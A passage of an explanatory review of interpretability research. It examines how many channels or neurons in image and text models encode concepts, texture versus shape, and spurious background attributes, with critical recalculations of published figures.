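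The labels alone suggest that some concepts are duplicated across channels. When Mu and Andreas labeled each ResNet-18 channel with a single concept, each label they found applied to 2.61 channels on average, with "pool table" applying to 15 and "house" to 12. Bau and colleagues also show pairs of channels for the same concept in the much deeper ResNet-152. The two best channels for trains have IoUs of 0.293 and 0.255, and those for dogs have IoUs of 0.216 and 0.193.

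Some of this duplication comes from coarse labels. When Mu and Andreas allowed three concepts per formula, the average fell to 1.03 channels per formula. Two of the "pool table" channels then had the formula "pool table OR golf course OR fairway", and two others had "pool table OR arcade machine OR slot machine", which suggests that the "pool table" channels were not simply copies of one another. However, long formulas rarely match exactly even when two channels behave almost identically, so channels with different formulas may still be redundant.

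Widening a layer adds new concepts only up to a point. Bau and colleagues tripled AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 channels and found many more distinct concepts. Widening it further, to 1,024 and then 2,048 channels, did not significantly increase the number of concepts. They suggest that the network may have reached a limit on how well it can separate concepts, or that scene recognition needs only a limited number of them.

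### How many units does it take to read a concept?

Counting labels cannot show how many channels are needed to recognise a concept. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) addressed this by training a separate probe for each concept. The probes were trained on Broden, mainly using an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs. Classification probes predict whether a concept appears anywhere in an image, for 1,189 concepts. Segmentation probes predict which pixels show it, for the 682 concepts with pixel-level labels.

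A segmentation probe computes

M = σ( Σₖ wₖ · 1[Aₖ > Tₖ] )

at each position. The bracket is 1 where the activation Aₖ of channel k exceeds its top-0.5% threshold Tₖ and 0 elsewhere, and wₖ is a learned weight. The function σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1, and the probe assigns the concept to every pixel with M above ½. A classification probe instead weights each channel's average activation over the whole image and adds a constant.

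Fong and Vedaldi compared these probes with single channels, which they call filters. The table gives the percentage of concepts for which the weighted combination did at least as well as the single filter on held-out images, from AlexNet's first convolutional layer to its last:

| Convolutional layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| First | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| Second | 86.8% | 90.2% |
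| Third | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| Fourth | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| Fifth | 75.7% | 88.1% |

Even for colours, combinations of filters did up to four times as well as single filters. Most of the exceptions look like failures of training rather than concepts with a dedicated filter. Of the 133 concepts for which the last-layer classification probe lost to a single filter, 103 had at most 20 positive training images, so the probe overfitted. For segmentation, the exceptions also included very small objects. However, the classification comparison may slightly understate how well single filters do, because Fong and Vedaldi used the filter with the largest weight in the full probe, which may not be the one that works best alone.

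To find how many filters a concept needs, they kept the F filters with the largest weights, retrained the probe on those, and repeated this for increasing F. In the last convolutional layer, average performance levelled off or peaked at the following points:

| Task | Kind of concept | Filters | Share of the layer's 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Scenes | about 15 | 6% |
| Classification | Most other categories | by 50 | 20% |
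| Segmentation | Materials and parts | 8 | 3% |
| Segmentation | Objects | 16 | 6% |
| Segmentation | Colours | 128 | 50% |

These figures are rough. For segmentation, Fong and Vedaldi tried only powers of two up to 128 and a few larger sets, so the true peak for objects could lie anywhere between 8 and 32. Each figure is also an average over many concepts. The 8 for materials and parts may be too low. Performance on these concepts fell when the probe had more filters, which Fong and Vedaldi attribute to unstable training on difficult targets, so a better-trained probe might have kept improving. The count for colours comes from a late layer, although colours, unlike concepts in general, did not become easier to read with depth.

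The table shows how many filters are enough to read a concept, not how many AlexNet uses. Scenes are the closest category in the table to a background such as ocean or forest. Their figure suggests that a few percent of a layer's filters can be enough to read a background, but that one filter is not.

Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions in Vision DNN*, still used Net2Vec's figure of 16 filters as a baseline for six newer networks, including vision transformers. Their method fits a separate set of weights to each image. The weights for one concept often fell into several clusters, such as nearby and distant cars, and the clusters for cars, buses and trucks overlapped. A probe trained on as few as 50 to 100 images averages out the smaller clusters. The 16 filters for an object may therefore be the total for several narrower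 concepts, as the neurons for "athlete" were.

### Do concepts share their units?

Fong and Vedaldi also counted how often each filter was the best one for a concept. In AlexNet's first layer, around 15% of filters were the best choice for at least 20 concepts in segmentation and at least 30 in classification. Each of the other layers also had several filters that were chosen as often, while many filters were never chosen.

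Some sharing is unavoidable in this count, because matching each of 1,189 concepts to one of the last layer's 256 filters gives an average of 4.6 concepts per filter, even if a filter detects most of its concepts poorly. The uneven distribution of concepts across filters is more informative than this average, and so are the examples. Filter 66 in the last layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, so it is a faceted unit with one broad meaning. Counting concepts cannot distinguish it from a filter that responds to unrelated things, such as sheep and fire engines.

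The learned weights are better evidence of how concepts share filters, because they cover all the filters at once. Fong and Vedaldi treated each concept's weights as a direction and measured the cosine similarity between concepts, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In segmentation, the most similar concepts were things of the same kind, such as dog and cat (0.81). In classification, they were often things that appear together. Bedroom had a similarity of 0.90 with headboard and 0.85 with bed, and street had a similarity of 0.74 with pavement.

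The classification results matter more for spurious attributes because these also appear together with the class. A probe for "bedroom" that is given only whole images can succeed by detecting beds, so its filters may represent beds more than bedrooms. A probe for water has the same problem if many of its training photographs contain ducks. The overlap then comes partly from the network and partly from the probe's training images, and similarity alone cannot show how much comes from each.

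### Are easily labelled units good for accuracy?

A unit with one clear meaning might seem more trustworthy than a polysemantic one. Mu and Andreas tested this by measuring the whole network's accuracy on the inputs that activate each unit. In the scene classifier, the network tended to be more accurate on these inputs when the unit's formula fitted better (a correlation of 0.31).

The relationship was reversed, with a correlation of −0.60, in a text model that decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. Mu and Andreas described neurons in the model's last hidden layer using formulas based on the presence of particular words, parts of speech and the overlap between the sentences. Such cues cannot settle whether one sentence implies another, so a neuron that these formulas describe well is probably a shortcut. One neuron fired when "man" appeared in the first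 sentence but not the second, and it pushed the model towards "contradiction". Another fired when "nobody" appeared in the second sentence. When they changed "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the model switched to "contradiction", although the correct answer was "neither".

A spurious attribute can therefore have a dedicated, easily labelled neuron. Whether a unit is polysemantic is a separate question from whether it encodes something spurious.

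Both kinds of unit can cause mistakes in image classifiers, but the mistakes seem to differ in how widely other networks share them. One channel that contributed to the class "clean room" also responded to igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor made ResNet-18 predict "clean room", but the other networks did not make this mistake. Another channel detected water that is not blue and contributed to "swimming hole". Turning the water blue changed the prediction to "grotto" in many of the networks trained on the same data. Mu and Andreas attribute the first error to a quirk of one network and the second to a bias in the training data. These are selected examples, but testing an error on several networks may be a practical way to tell an accidental mixture of concepts from a spurious correlation.

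### When one word looks like two concepts

Some neurons in language models appear to mix concepts because they respond to a word with several meanings. For example, a neuron that fires for "bank" in sentences about both lenders and rivers seems to mix finance with geography, but it may only detect the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) estimated how much of the overlap between neurons' responses comes from such shared word forms.

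They took 407 nouns and verbs with at least two distinct senses and examined nine transformers with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. At the target word in each sentence, they recorded the activations of the neurons in the model's feed-forward layers, and they computed the cosine similarity of these activations for four kinds of sentence pair:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
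| Same word | S_both: "bank" as a lender, twice | S_form: "bank" as a lender and as a riverside |
| Different word | S_meaning: a word and its synonym | S_neither: two unrelated words |

From these they calculated a lexical contribution ratio:

R = (S_form − S_meaning) / (S_both − S_neither)

R is 0 if a shared word and a shared meaning add equally to the similarity, and 1 if the word accounts for all of it. If the two effects add up, as Ait Hou and Hwa's checks roughly support, the word's share of the total effect is (1 + R)/2, not R. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for one word in two senses and 0.076 for synonyms, and R was 0.45. The word form therefore contributed a little under three quarters of the effect, and the meaning contributed the rest.

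R was above zero in every layer of every model, and it was generally lower in deeper layers:

| Model | R in the input embeddings | R in the first layer | Lowest R in any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| BERT | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.25 |

The embeddings are the vectors that represent each word before the first layer processes it. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the neurons do more than inherit the effect from these vectors, but the table supports this only modestly. In GPT-2 the first layer exceeds the embeddings by 0.02, and in BERT and ELECTRA it falls below them.

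Shared word forms explain much of the measured overlap, but most neurons flagged as polysemantic keep the flag after the scores are corrected. Among inputs with ambiguous words, about 57% of the pairs that activated neurons flagged by standard scores shared a word form. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the scores in GPT-2, only 6.5% of the flagged neurons in layer 6 lost the flag, and 10.4% on average across layers. They call this a lower bound because the correction considers only the 50 most word-specific neurons for each word.

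A neuron that responds alike to both senses of a word may not be specific to that word. Ait Hou and Hwa describe a sparse-autoencoder feature in GPT-2 that responded alike to both senses of 232 words. They interpret it as encoding word form, but it was active on 47.5% of all inputs, so it cannot identify any one of those words.

The result makes removal look somewhat less risky when the shortcut is a particular word. If a biography classifier relies on "she", a neuron that fires on "she" in every context is a clean detector of the shortcut. A score based on the topics of the sentences that activate the neuron would make it seem to encode several concepts, which might discourage an engineer from removing it.

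A shortcut is harder to remove when it depends on an ambiguous word. Suppose "model" is associated with women's biographies when it refers to fashion but not when it refers to statistics. Silencing neurons that respond to both senses would remove the shortcut, but also a legitimate clue to a statistician's job. Under 1% of GPT-2's neurons in any layer strongly separated word senses. A probe on such neurons identified the sense with 91% accuracy, compared with 42% for neurons that did not distinguish senses.

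As the biographies showed, gender also spans many words. Activation patterns overlap less between two words with the same meaning than between two meanings of one word, so the neurons that respond most to "she" may not be those that respond most to "mother". Counting only the neurons that respond to pronouns could therefore miss others that encode gender. Ait Hou and Hwa did not test this, but it follows from their comparison.

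Even a single word may be hard to erase by deleting neurons. Probes identified the word with about 85% accuracy whether given neurons that separated its senses, neurons that ignored them, or randomly chosen neurons, so information about the word is widespread. But removing 20 directions, each of which can involve many neurons, from GPT-2's activations reduced the average R from 0.65 to 0.41. Removing 50 directions, or 1.6% of the total, reduced it to below zero.

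## How many units in image classifiers encode texture and shape?

Surface texture can be a spurious attribute in any classifier of photographs. Wrinkled grey skin predicts the label "elephant", but people still recognise an elephant in a line drawing that has no such skin. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) proposed that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on the overall shape of objects. The evidence came from cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. A network's shape bias is the number of these images it assigns to the shape's class, divided by the number it assigns to either class. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet has a shape bias of 22%, compared with 81% for one trained on stylised ImageNet, in which the photographs are repainted with unrelated textures.

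These percentages describe the network's predictions, not its units. In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) estimated how many channels encode shape and how many encode texture.

### From image pairs to a count

The method comes from Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*. It rests on the idea that a channel that encodes texture should respond similarly to two images that share only their texture. Islam and colleagues applied it in four steps:

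1. Take photographs that contain a single object and repaint each of them in the same five textures.
2. Form two kinds of pair. A shape pair is one photograph in two different textures. A texture pair is two photographs of different classes in the same texture.
3. For each channel and each kind of pair, compute the correlation ρ between the channel's activation on the first image and on the second.
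4. Combine the channels' correlations into a score s for shape and another for texture, add a fixed score for everything else (the "residual"), and convert the three scores into numbers of channels.

The correlation stands in for mutual information, which is at least −½ log(1 − ρ²) if the activations follow a bell curve. The last step uses a softmax, a formula that turns any set of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. With N channels in the layer, the count for factor k is

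N_k = N × exp(s_k) / [ exp(s_shape) + exp(s_texture) + exp(s_residual) ]

The table covers the final stage of several networks, which has 2,048 channels in each. BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 that process the image only in small patches, so they cannot use shapes larger than a patch. The number in a BagNet's name is the patch width in pixels. The last column gives the number of channels that Network Dissection labels with a texture, material or colour because their strongest activations overlap with image regions that show it.

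| Network and training images | Shape | Texture | Residual | Texture, by dissection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 349 | 692 | 1,007 | 499 |
| ResNet-50, stylised ImageNet | 536 | 477 | 1,035 | – |
| ResNet-50, both, then ImageNet again | 376 | 640 | 1,032 | – |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 371 | 661 | 1,016 | 433 |
| BagNet-33, ImageNet | 284 | 825 | 939 | 592 |
| BagNet-9, ImageNet | 276 | 841 | 931 | 537 |

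The networks mostly differ as expected. Training on stylised images raises the shape count and lowers the texture count, and the same happens in AlexNet and in VGG-16, another early convolutional network. BagNets have more texture channels and fewer shape channels than the ordinary ResNet-50. Dissection also finds more texture channels in BagNets than in ResNets, although its count falls from 623 in BagNet-17 to 537 in BagNet-9. Islam and colleagues suggest that patches nine pixels wide may be too small for recognising some of the textures used in dissection. Dissection can't be used to check the shape counts because its image collection has no shape labels.

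In the ImageNet ResNet-50, the share of shape channels rises from 12.5% in the first stage to 17.0% in the fifth, while the texture share falls from 42.2% to 33.8%. Training on stylised images leaves the first three stages almost unchanged and has most of its effect in the fifth, where the shape share reaches 26.2%. The number of texture channels starts high and falls during training on either set of images.

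### What "692 texture units" means

The formula combines all the channels' correlations into a count without determining whether any particular channel encodes texture. It therefore does not show that 692 identifiable channels encode texture and 349 others encode shape.

The published description of the scores also cannot be quite right. Esser and colleagues describe each score as the sum of the correlations over all N channels and set the residual score to N, as do Islam and colleagues. *Large Separable Kernel Attention* (2023), which reuses the method, also describes a sum. But a softmax is extremely sensitive to differences between large scores. If the average texture correlation were 0.9, the texture score would be about 205 below the residual score of 2,048, and the texture count would be zero. Sums could yield counts of 349 and 692 only if both average correlations were above 0.999,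 which is implausible for a network that responds differently to shape and texture.

The counts make sense if the scores are averages. Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision*, state the formula this way, with a residual score of 1. Dividing two counts then cancels the denominator, which makes it possible to recover the average correlations:

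s_shape = 1 + ln(349 / 1,007) ≈ −0.06

s_texture = 1 + ln(692 / 1,007) ≈ 0.62

None of the papers makes this calculation or the ones below. Oddly, a network with 349 shape channels has an average shape correlation slightly below zero. If the correlation were exactly zero and the texture score stayed the same, the shape count would be 2,048 / (1 + e^0.62 + e) ≈ 367. A layer with zero correlation for both properties would have 434 shape channels and 434 texture channels. If every channel had a perfect correlation for both, each count would be only 683.

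The correlation is probably negative because the two images in a shape pair always have different textures. If a channel responds only to texture and its response to the first image is above its average, its mean response to the other four textures is below that average. The second image always has one of those four textures. With five equally common textures, this gives a correlation of −0.25, not 0.

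This makes it possible to estimate how much shape the channels carry. Suppose a channel's activation is the sum of a part that depends on the photograph, a part that depends on the texture, and independent noise. The texture correlation is then roughly the texture part's share of the variance, and the shape correlation is the photograph's share minus a quarter of the texture's share. Averaged over the channels, this gives:

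| Network | Shape count | Shape correlation | Variance from the photograph | Variance from the texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 349 | −0.06 | 10% | 62% |
| ResNet-50, stylised ImageNet | 536 | 0.34 | 40% | 23% |
| BagNet-9, ImageNet | 276 | −0.22 | 1% | 90% |

By this estimate, BagNet-9 barely responds to shape, which fits its nine-pixel view, but the formula still gives it 276 shape channels. If the ImageNet ResNet-50 responded to texture as it does now but not to shape, the formula would give it about 322 shape channels, not far below the published 349. The 12.5% in its first stage is eight of 64 channels. The formula gives the same result for a layer that responds almost entirely to texture and not at all to shape, so the 12.5% is poor evidence that the first stage encodes shape.

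Esser and colleagues report a similar case in the original paper, where they applied the formula to 64 dimensions of a classifier that had learned to recognise digits regardless of colour. The formula gave 22 dimensions for the digit and 11 for colour. If the scores are averages, a colour correlation of zero would also give 11.

Islam and colleagues warn that the absolute numbers depend on the residual score and the choice of normalisation, just as dissection's numbers depend on its thresholds. Raising the residual score from 1 to 2, for example, would reduce the texture count from 692 to 375. They consider the results comparable across networks, and the calculations support this. The counts rank the three networks in the table correctly, even though they are not tallies of units.

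The 62% also depends on the choice of images. It describes how channels vary on pictures repainted entirely in one of five strong textures. Repainting changes colours as well, so some of the 62% may be a response to colour. The share could be much smaller in ordinary photographs, where textures differ less. "Shape" is also broad, because a shape pair shares the layout of the entire photograph, including the background.

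Counting the units that encode an attribute requires applying a threshold to each channel. *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (Kowal, Siam and colleagues, 2022) does this for video networks, comparing static information (what a single frame shows) with dynamic information (what changes between frames). It counts a channel as encoding a property if its correlation exceeds 0.5, and puts channels that pass for both in a separate "joint" group. In the last layer of one network, the softmax gave 38.4% static and 21.4% dynamic channels. With the threshold, the same layer had only static and joint channels, so every channel that encoded dynamic information also encoded static information. Texture and shape may overlap in the same way in image classifiers, and a softmax count cannot show this.

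### Do texture and shape compete for units?

Oliveira and colleagues applied the formula to the second-to-last layer of 624 ImageNet models, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. Shape accounted for about 18% to 27% of the units and texture for about 21% to 32%. Models with more shape units had fewer texture units (r = −0.91), with about one fewer texture unit for each additional shape unit on average. Oliveira and colleagues interpret this as competition, in which better models replace texture units with shape units.

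Some of this trade-off is built into the measure. The shares must add up to 100%, so a drop in the texture score raises the shape count even if the shape score stays the same. Because of how the shape pairs are built, a weaker response to texture also makes the shape correlation less negative, which raises the count further. In ResNet-50, stylised training raised the shape count by 187. Reducing the texture share of the variance from 62% to 23%, without any increase in the photograph's share, would have raised it by about 76.

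Correlations create a further trade-off because they measure a property's share of a channel's total variance. Suppose every channel in a layer of 2,048 responds equally strongly to shape and texture, with no noise. The formula gives 512 shape channels and 580 texture channels. If only the response to shape doubles, the formula gives 716 shape channels and 413 texture channels. The layer appears to have exchanged 167 texture channels for 204 shape channels, but its response to texture has not changed. This is close to the one-for-one exchange that Oliveira and colleagues found, so their result does not show that networks must lose texture information to gain shape information.

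The balance between the two counts gives some information about behaviour. Across the 624 models, shape's share of the combined shape and texture count had a correlation of 0.66 with shape bias measured on a different set of pictures, cue-conflict images. However, shape bias is also a ratio, so it too rises when a network only gets worse at recognising texture. This shared flaw may partly explain the correlation.

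### Keeping and removing the top-ranked channels

If the ranking behind the counts is meaningful, the top shape channels should matter more for tasks that need shape. Islam and colleagues tested this with image segmentation. A small read-out network has to mark the object in an ordinary photograph using only the frozen activations of a ResNet-50. In one version of the task it marks the object's outline, and in the other it also assigns a class to every pixel. The score is the IoU between predicted and correct regions, averaged over classes.

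The keep test kept only the top-ranked channels for shape or for texture and trained a new read-out on them. For the ImageNet model, the texture channels gave better segmentation than the same percentage of shape channels, while for the stylised model the shape channels did better. This suggests that the ranking picks up a real difference between the two networks. However, the ImageNet result also casts doubt on the labels, because the "texture" channels were better than the "shape" channels even for finding outlines. One possible reason is that a change of texture often marks an object's edge, so a channel that responds to texture can still help to locate a shape.

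The removal test zeroes the top-ranked channels and reuses the read-outs trained on all the channels. The table shows the segmentation scores with 300 of the 2,048 channels removed.

| Channels removed | ImageNet model, classes | ImageNet model, outlines | Stylised model, classes | Stylised model, outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.9 | 70.6 | 53.7 | 76.4 |
| Top 300 for shape | 38.0 | 61.6 | 25.8 | 58.6 |
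| Top 300 for texture | 37.6 | 66.3 | 27.9 | 55.0 |
| Top 300 for residual | 40.0 | 62.9 | 30.1 | 62.3 |

When the read-out also had to identify classes, removing any of the three groups of 300 channels had a similar effect. In the ImageNet model, removing shape channels lowered performance by 12.9 points, texture channels by 13.3 and residual channels by 10.9. Most of the drop therefore does not depend on what the channels supposedly encode. The information needed for segmentation may be spread across all three groups, or the groups may overlap, since one channel can rank highly for both shape and texture. Some of the drop could also occur because the read-out was trained without any channels set to zero. A comparison with randomly chosen channels would help separate these explanations, but the paper does not include one.

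Islam and colleagues suggest that shape and texture are the two most important factors for the network, because removing residual channels did the least damage. The outline scores do not support this for the ImageNet model, in which removing residual channels did more damage than removing texture channels, whether they removed 100, 200 or 300 channels.

They also argue that the stylised model relies more on its shape channels, since increasing the number of removed shape channels from 100 to 300 lowered its class segmentation score by 11.3 points, compared with 8.4 for the ImageNet model. But the same increase in removed texture channels also lowered the stylised model's score by 11.3 points. The comparison between the models is also unfair, because the starting scores match those of a one-layer read-out for the ImageNet model and a three-layer read-out for the stylised model, and the deeper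 read-out may be more sensitive to missing channels.

Neither test measured classification accuracy, so they do not show which channels the classifier uses to choose a label.

A model with more shape channels does not always contain more recoverable shape information. The stylised model has 187 more shape channels than the ImageNet model, but with three-layer read-outs on ordinary photographs it scored lower for outlines, at 76.4 against 79.8. On repainted photographs it scored higher, at 60.3 against 45.7. Stylised training seems to help information about outlines survive a change of texture rather than increase the total amount.

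### Texture in the weak responses

So far, each channel has had one score for texture and one for shape, but the strong and weak parts of its activation map may carry different information. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* by splitting each channel's map into its strongest activations and the rest.

The experiments used VGG-16 and a program that gradually adjusts an image until its activation statistics match those of a target photograph. The image kept recognisable parts of objects when the program matched all the activations, but lost most of this structure and kept texture when it matched only the weaker ones. In a related test, images that reproduced only the strong activations showed the layout of the scene with little detail, while images that reproduced only the weak ones showed local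 textures. These are visual demonstrations on selected images, so they do not measure how completely the strong and weak activations separate shape from texture.

Li and colleagues kept only the strongest 10% or 20% of activations in each channel of AlexNet and VGG-16 and set the others to zero. Without retraining, this raised shape bias to at least the level of the best vision transformers in the comparison. They also trained a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes with a layer that kept the strongest 20% of activations. The layer raised accuracy from 49.3% to 55.4% on repainted images and from 87.8% to 89.4% on ordinary images. A second set of ten classes gave similar gains.

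If texture is mostly in the weak responses, removing whole channels is a crude way to remove it, because this also removes each channel's strong responses. A channel could then detect shape at some positions and texture at others, so counting it as only one or the other would be wrong. Dissection, which uses only the strongest 0.5% of activations, is likely to miss some of this texture.

### Is the texture bias real?

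The unit counts attracted interest because of the claim that ImageNet networks rely on texture. Newer tests have weakened that claim, mainly by casting doubt on the cue-conflict images used to support it.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that these images spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which gives the texture's class an advantage. The "texture" also includes colours and small pieces of shape. Their alternative is to weaken one property at a time and measure how much accuracy remains. To suppress texture, they smoothed surfaces with a filter that preserves edges. To suppress shape, they cut the image into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3 × 3 grid to disrupt overall shape and a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape, such as the outline of an ear. The table shows accuracy as a percentage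 of accuracy on the original images:

| | Texture suppressed | Overall shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95% | 96% | 76% | 98% |
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |

The basic ResNet-50 performs far worse without local shape than without texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence.

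However, the paper measured that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in the images, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also adds artificial edges between the pieces. For both reasons, the gap between 80% and 28% exaggerates how much more the network depends on shape than on texture. The 80% figure still shows that the network can do without much of the fine texture in a photograph, even though texture explains most of the variation in its channels on repainted images.

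The result also depends on the type of image. ResNet-50s trained on aerial photographs lost much more accuracy when Burgert and colleagues suppressed texture. But texture arguably defines classes such as farmland, so an engineer would not want to remove the channels that encode it.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested shape and texture on separate images. They chose ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as strawberries, and made images that showed only that property. For each image they recorded how high the network ranked the correct class, then averaged 1/rank separately for the shape and texture images. Texture preference is the texture average divided by the sum of the two averages. It was 0.49 for an ImageNet ResNet-50, which is nearly balanced, while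 cue-conflict images, which combine the two properties, gave 0.77. Because each of the new images shows only one property, this score measures how well the network can use each property alone, not which it follows when they conflict.

Kim and colleagues also explain that a ratio can mislead, because a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The share of shape units that Oliveira and colleagues report can mislead in the same way, since it can rise without the network getting any better at recognising shapes.

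*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) measures shape recognition directly instead of using the ratio. It tests models on pairs of generated pictures. The two pictures in a pair contain the same 16 square pieces, arranged to show, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A model scores only if it classifies both correctly, which requires it to use the arrangement of the pieces. Guessing among the nine classes would succeed less than 2% of the time. The results varied widely, even between models with similar ImageNet accuracy. A standard vision transformer got 24% of the pairs right, while one trained to match images with text got 78%.

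Doshi and colleagues found that stylised training greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on this score. Keeping only the strongest activations, as Li and colleagues did, also raised shape bias without improving the score. Both methods seem to make networks rely less on texture without teaching them how an object's parts fit together. The rise from 349 to 536 shape units after stylised training is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned to recognise whole shapes.

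## How many units encode backgrounds and facial attributes?

The formula used for textures gave counts in the hundreds but did not identify which channels were involved. For backgrounds and facial attributes, researchers have examined individual units, and their counts range from two or three channels to most of a layer.

### Three channels in a Waterbirds network

You et al. argue that the number is very small. Their main evidence is the experiment described earlier, in which zeroing one to three channels of a ResNet-50 shifted training accuracy by up to 11.96 points in the minority groups of Waterbirds but by at most 2.15 in the majority groups.

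Waterbirds has only 184 training images of landbirds on water, so 11.96 points is 22 images. The 2.15 points in the majority groups is at least as many images, about 23 if the group is waterbirds on water and about 75 if it is landbirds on land.

The 11.96 points also came from ranking channels by loss gradient, which selects different channels for each group. Ranking by the size of their weights selects the same channels for every group, so the comparison is fairer. The table shows how many points training accuracy shifted under the weight ranking, with the number of training images in brackets.

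| Group | 1 channel zeroed | 2 channels | 3 channels | 5 channels | 10 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land (3,498) | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 3.70 | 4.06 |
| Landbirds on water (184) | 4.90 | 3.07 | 1.63 | 20.72 | 20.01 |
| Waterbirds on land (56) | 3.57 | 7.15 | 10.72 | 4.55 | 9.07 |
| Waterbirds on water (1,057) | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 1.26 | 1.42 |

The minority groups still shift more, but erratically. The 10.72-point shift for waterbirds on land amounts to six images. You et al. consider three channels enough to show the effect, yet going from three to five raises the shift for landbirds on water from 1.63 points to 20.72. If a few channels do encode something specific to this group, most of them are not among the top three by weight.

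On CelebA, zeroing one channel shifted accuracy on blond men by 10.2 points, and zeroing three shifted it by 9.7. The contrast with the other groups was weaker there, because one of the three larger groups shifted by about 5 points.

Even where the contrast is strong, the network's low initial accuracy on the minority groups may explain it. Before any zeroing, this network classified over 97% of the majority training images correctly, but only 47.8% of the landbirds on water and 69.6% of the waterbirds on land. The networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained got at least 99.9% right in every group. When accuracy is near 50%, many images lie close to the decision boundary, and a small disturbance is enough to change how they are classified.

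A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that the network's margin in favour of the correct class follows a bell curve in each group, and that zeroing some channels lowers every margin by 0.3 standard deviations. The disturbance is identical for all four groups, but its effect on accuracy is not:

| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.3% | 94.9% | 2.5 |
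| Landbirds on water | 47.8% | 36.2% | 11.7 |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 58.5% | 11.2 |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.6% | 95.4% | 2.3 |

These drops are very close to the published maxima of 11.96 and 2.15, so the contrast could appear even if the channels had no special connection to the minority groups. Zeroing randomly chosen channels would help test this, but You and colleagues do not report that control.

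The calculation doesn't undermine their argument from test accuracy. Minority test images should also lie near the boundary, because the network classifies only 35.7% and 57.0% of them correctly. The same disturbance would therefore lower minority test accuracy by 10 to 12 points too. But zeroing the top one to three channels by weight shifted it by at most 2.5 points, which fits the idea that the channels memorise particular training images. This evidence is thin, because for landbirds on water, zeroing three channels shifted test accuracy slightly more than training accuracy (2.17 points against 1.63). The case for memorisation rests mostly on the waterbirds on land, where the largest training shift amounted to those six images.

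The direction of the shifts also suggests that these are not background channels. A channel that detects water and pushes the network towards "waterbird" causes mistakes on landbirds over water, so removing it should raise accuracy in that group. In one variant, You et al. replaced the weights of the top channels by gradient with small random numbers. Accuracy fell by 7 to 12 points on landbirds over water and by 3 to 7 points on waterbirds over land, while accuracy on the majority groups stayed about the same or rose by up to 1.8 points. On balance, these channels were helping the network classify birds on the backgrounds where the shortcut fails.

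You et al. also built a training method around the channels. It masks the top 0.01% of channels (two or three in a ResNet-50) in a copy of the network, then trains the full network to produce features similar to the copy's. With channels ranked by weight, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 64.0% to 80.9%, but masking ten times as many channels gave 79.9%, and masking 10% of them, or roughly 2,500, still gave 73.8%. When channels were ranked by gradient instead, masking 10% wrecked the network. Much of the benefit also depends on other parts of the method, since accuracy fell to 71.3% when a squared-error term in the training objective was replaced with the more usual cross-entropy. The method does improve accuracy, but that is poor evidence that two or three channels were the problem.

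### Silencing the dimensions that go with mistakes

NeuronTune, the repair method from Zheng and colleagues, does not assume that only a few units encode a spurious attribute. In a ResNet-50, it flags units among the 2,048 dimensions of the last hidden layer, silences them, and then retrains the last layer. It flags a dimension if δ, its median activation on a class's mistakes minus its median on that class's correct predictions, is above zero for at least one class.

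Zheng and colleagues do not report the number of flagged dimensions, and it would be hard to interpret anyway. Two medians are rarely equal, so a dimension unrelated to the mistakes has about an even chance of being flagged for each class. With two classes and independent errors, the rule would flag about three quarters of such dimensions.

The rule can also flag dimensions that encode the bird. The landbirds that a network mistakes for waterbirds probably include some with duck-like bills. A dimension that detects such bills would then be more active on the mistakes than on the correctly classified landbirds.

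The paper's example images suggest that background plays a large part. For landbirds, the three dimensions with the highest δ responded mainly to water, and for waterbirds the top three responded mainly to land. But the three with the lowest δ for waterbirds responded to water as well as to features of the birds. Such a dimension can look harmless for one class and biased for the other, and NeuronTune silences any dimension it identifies as biased for either class.

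Whatever their number, the flagged dimensions clearly matter to the classifier. The table compares worst-group accuracy with and without silencing.

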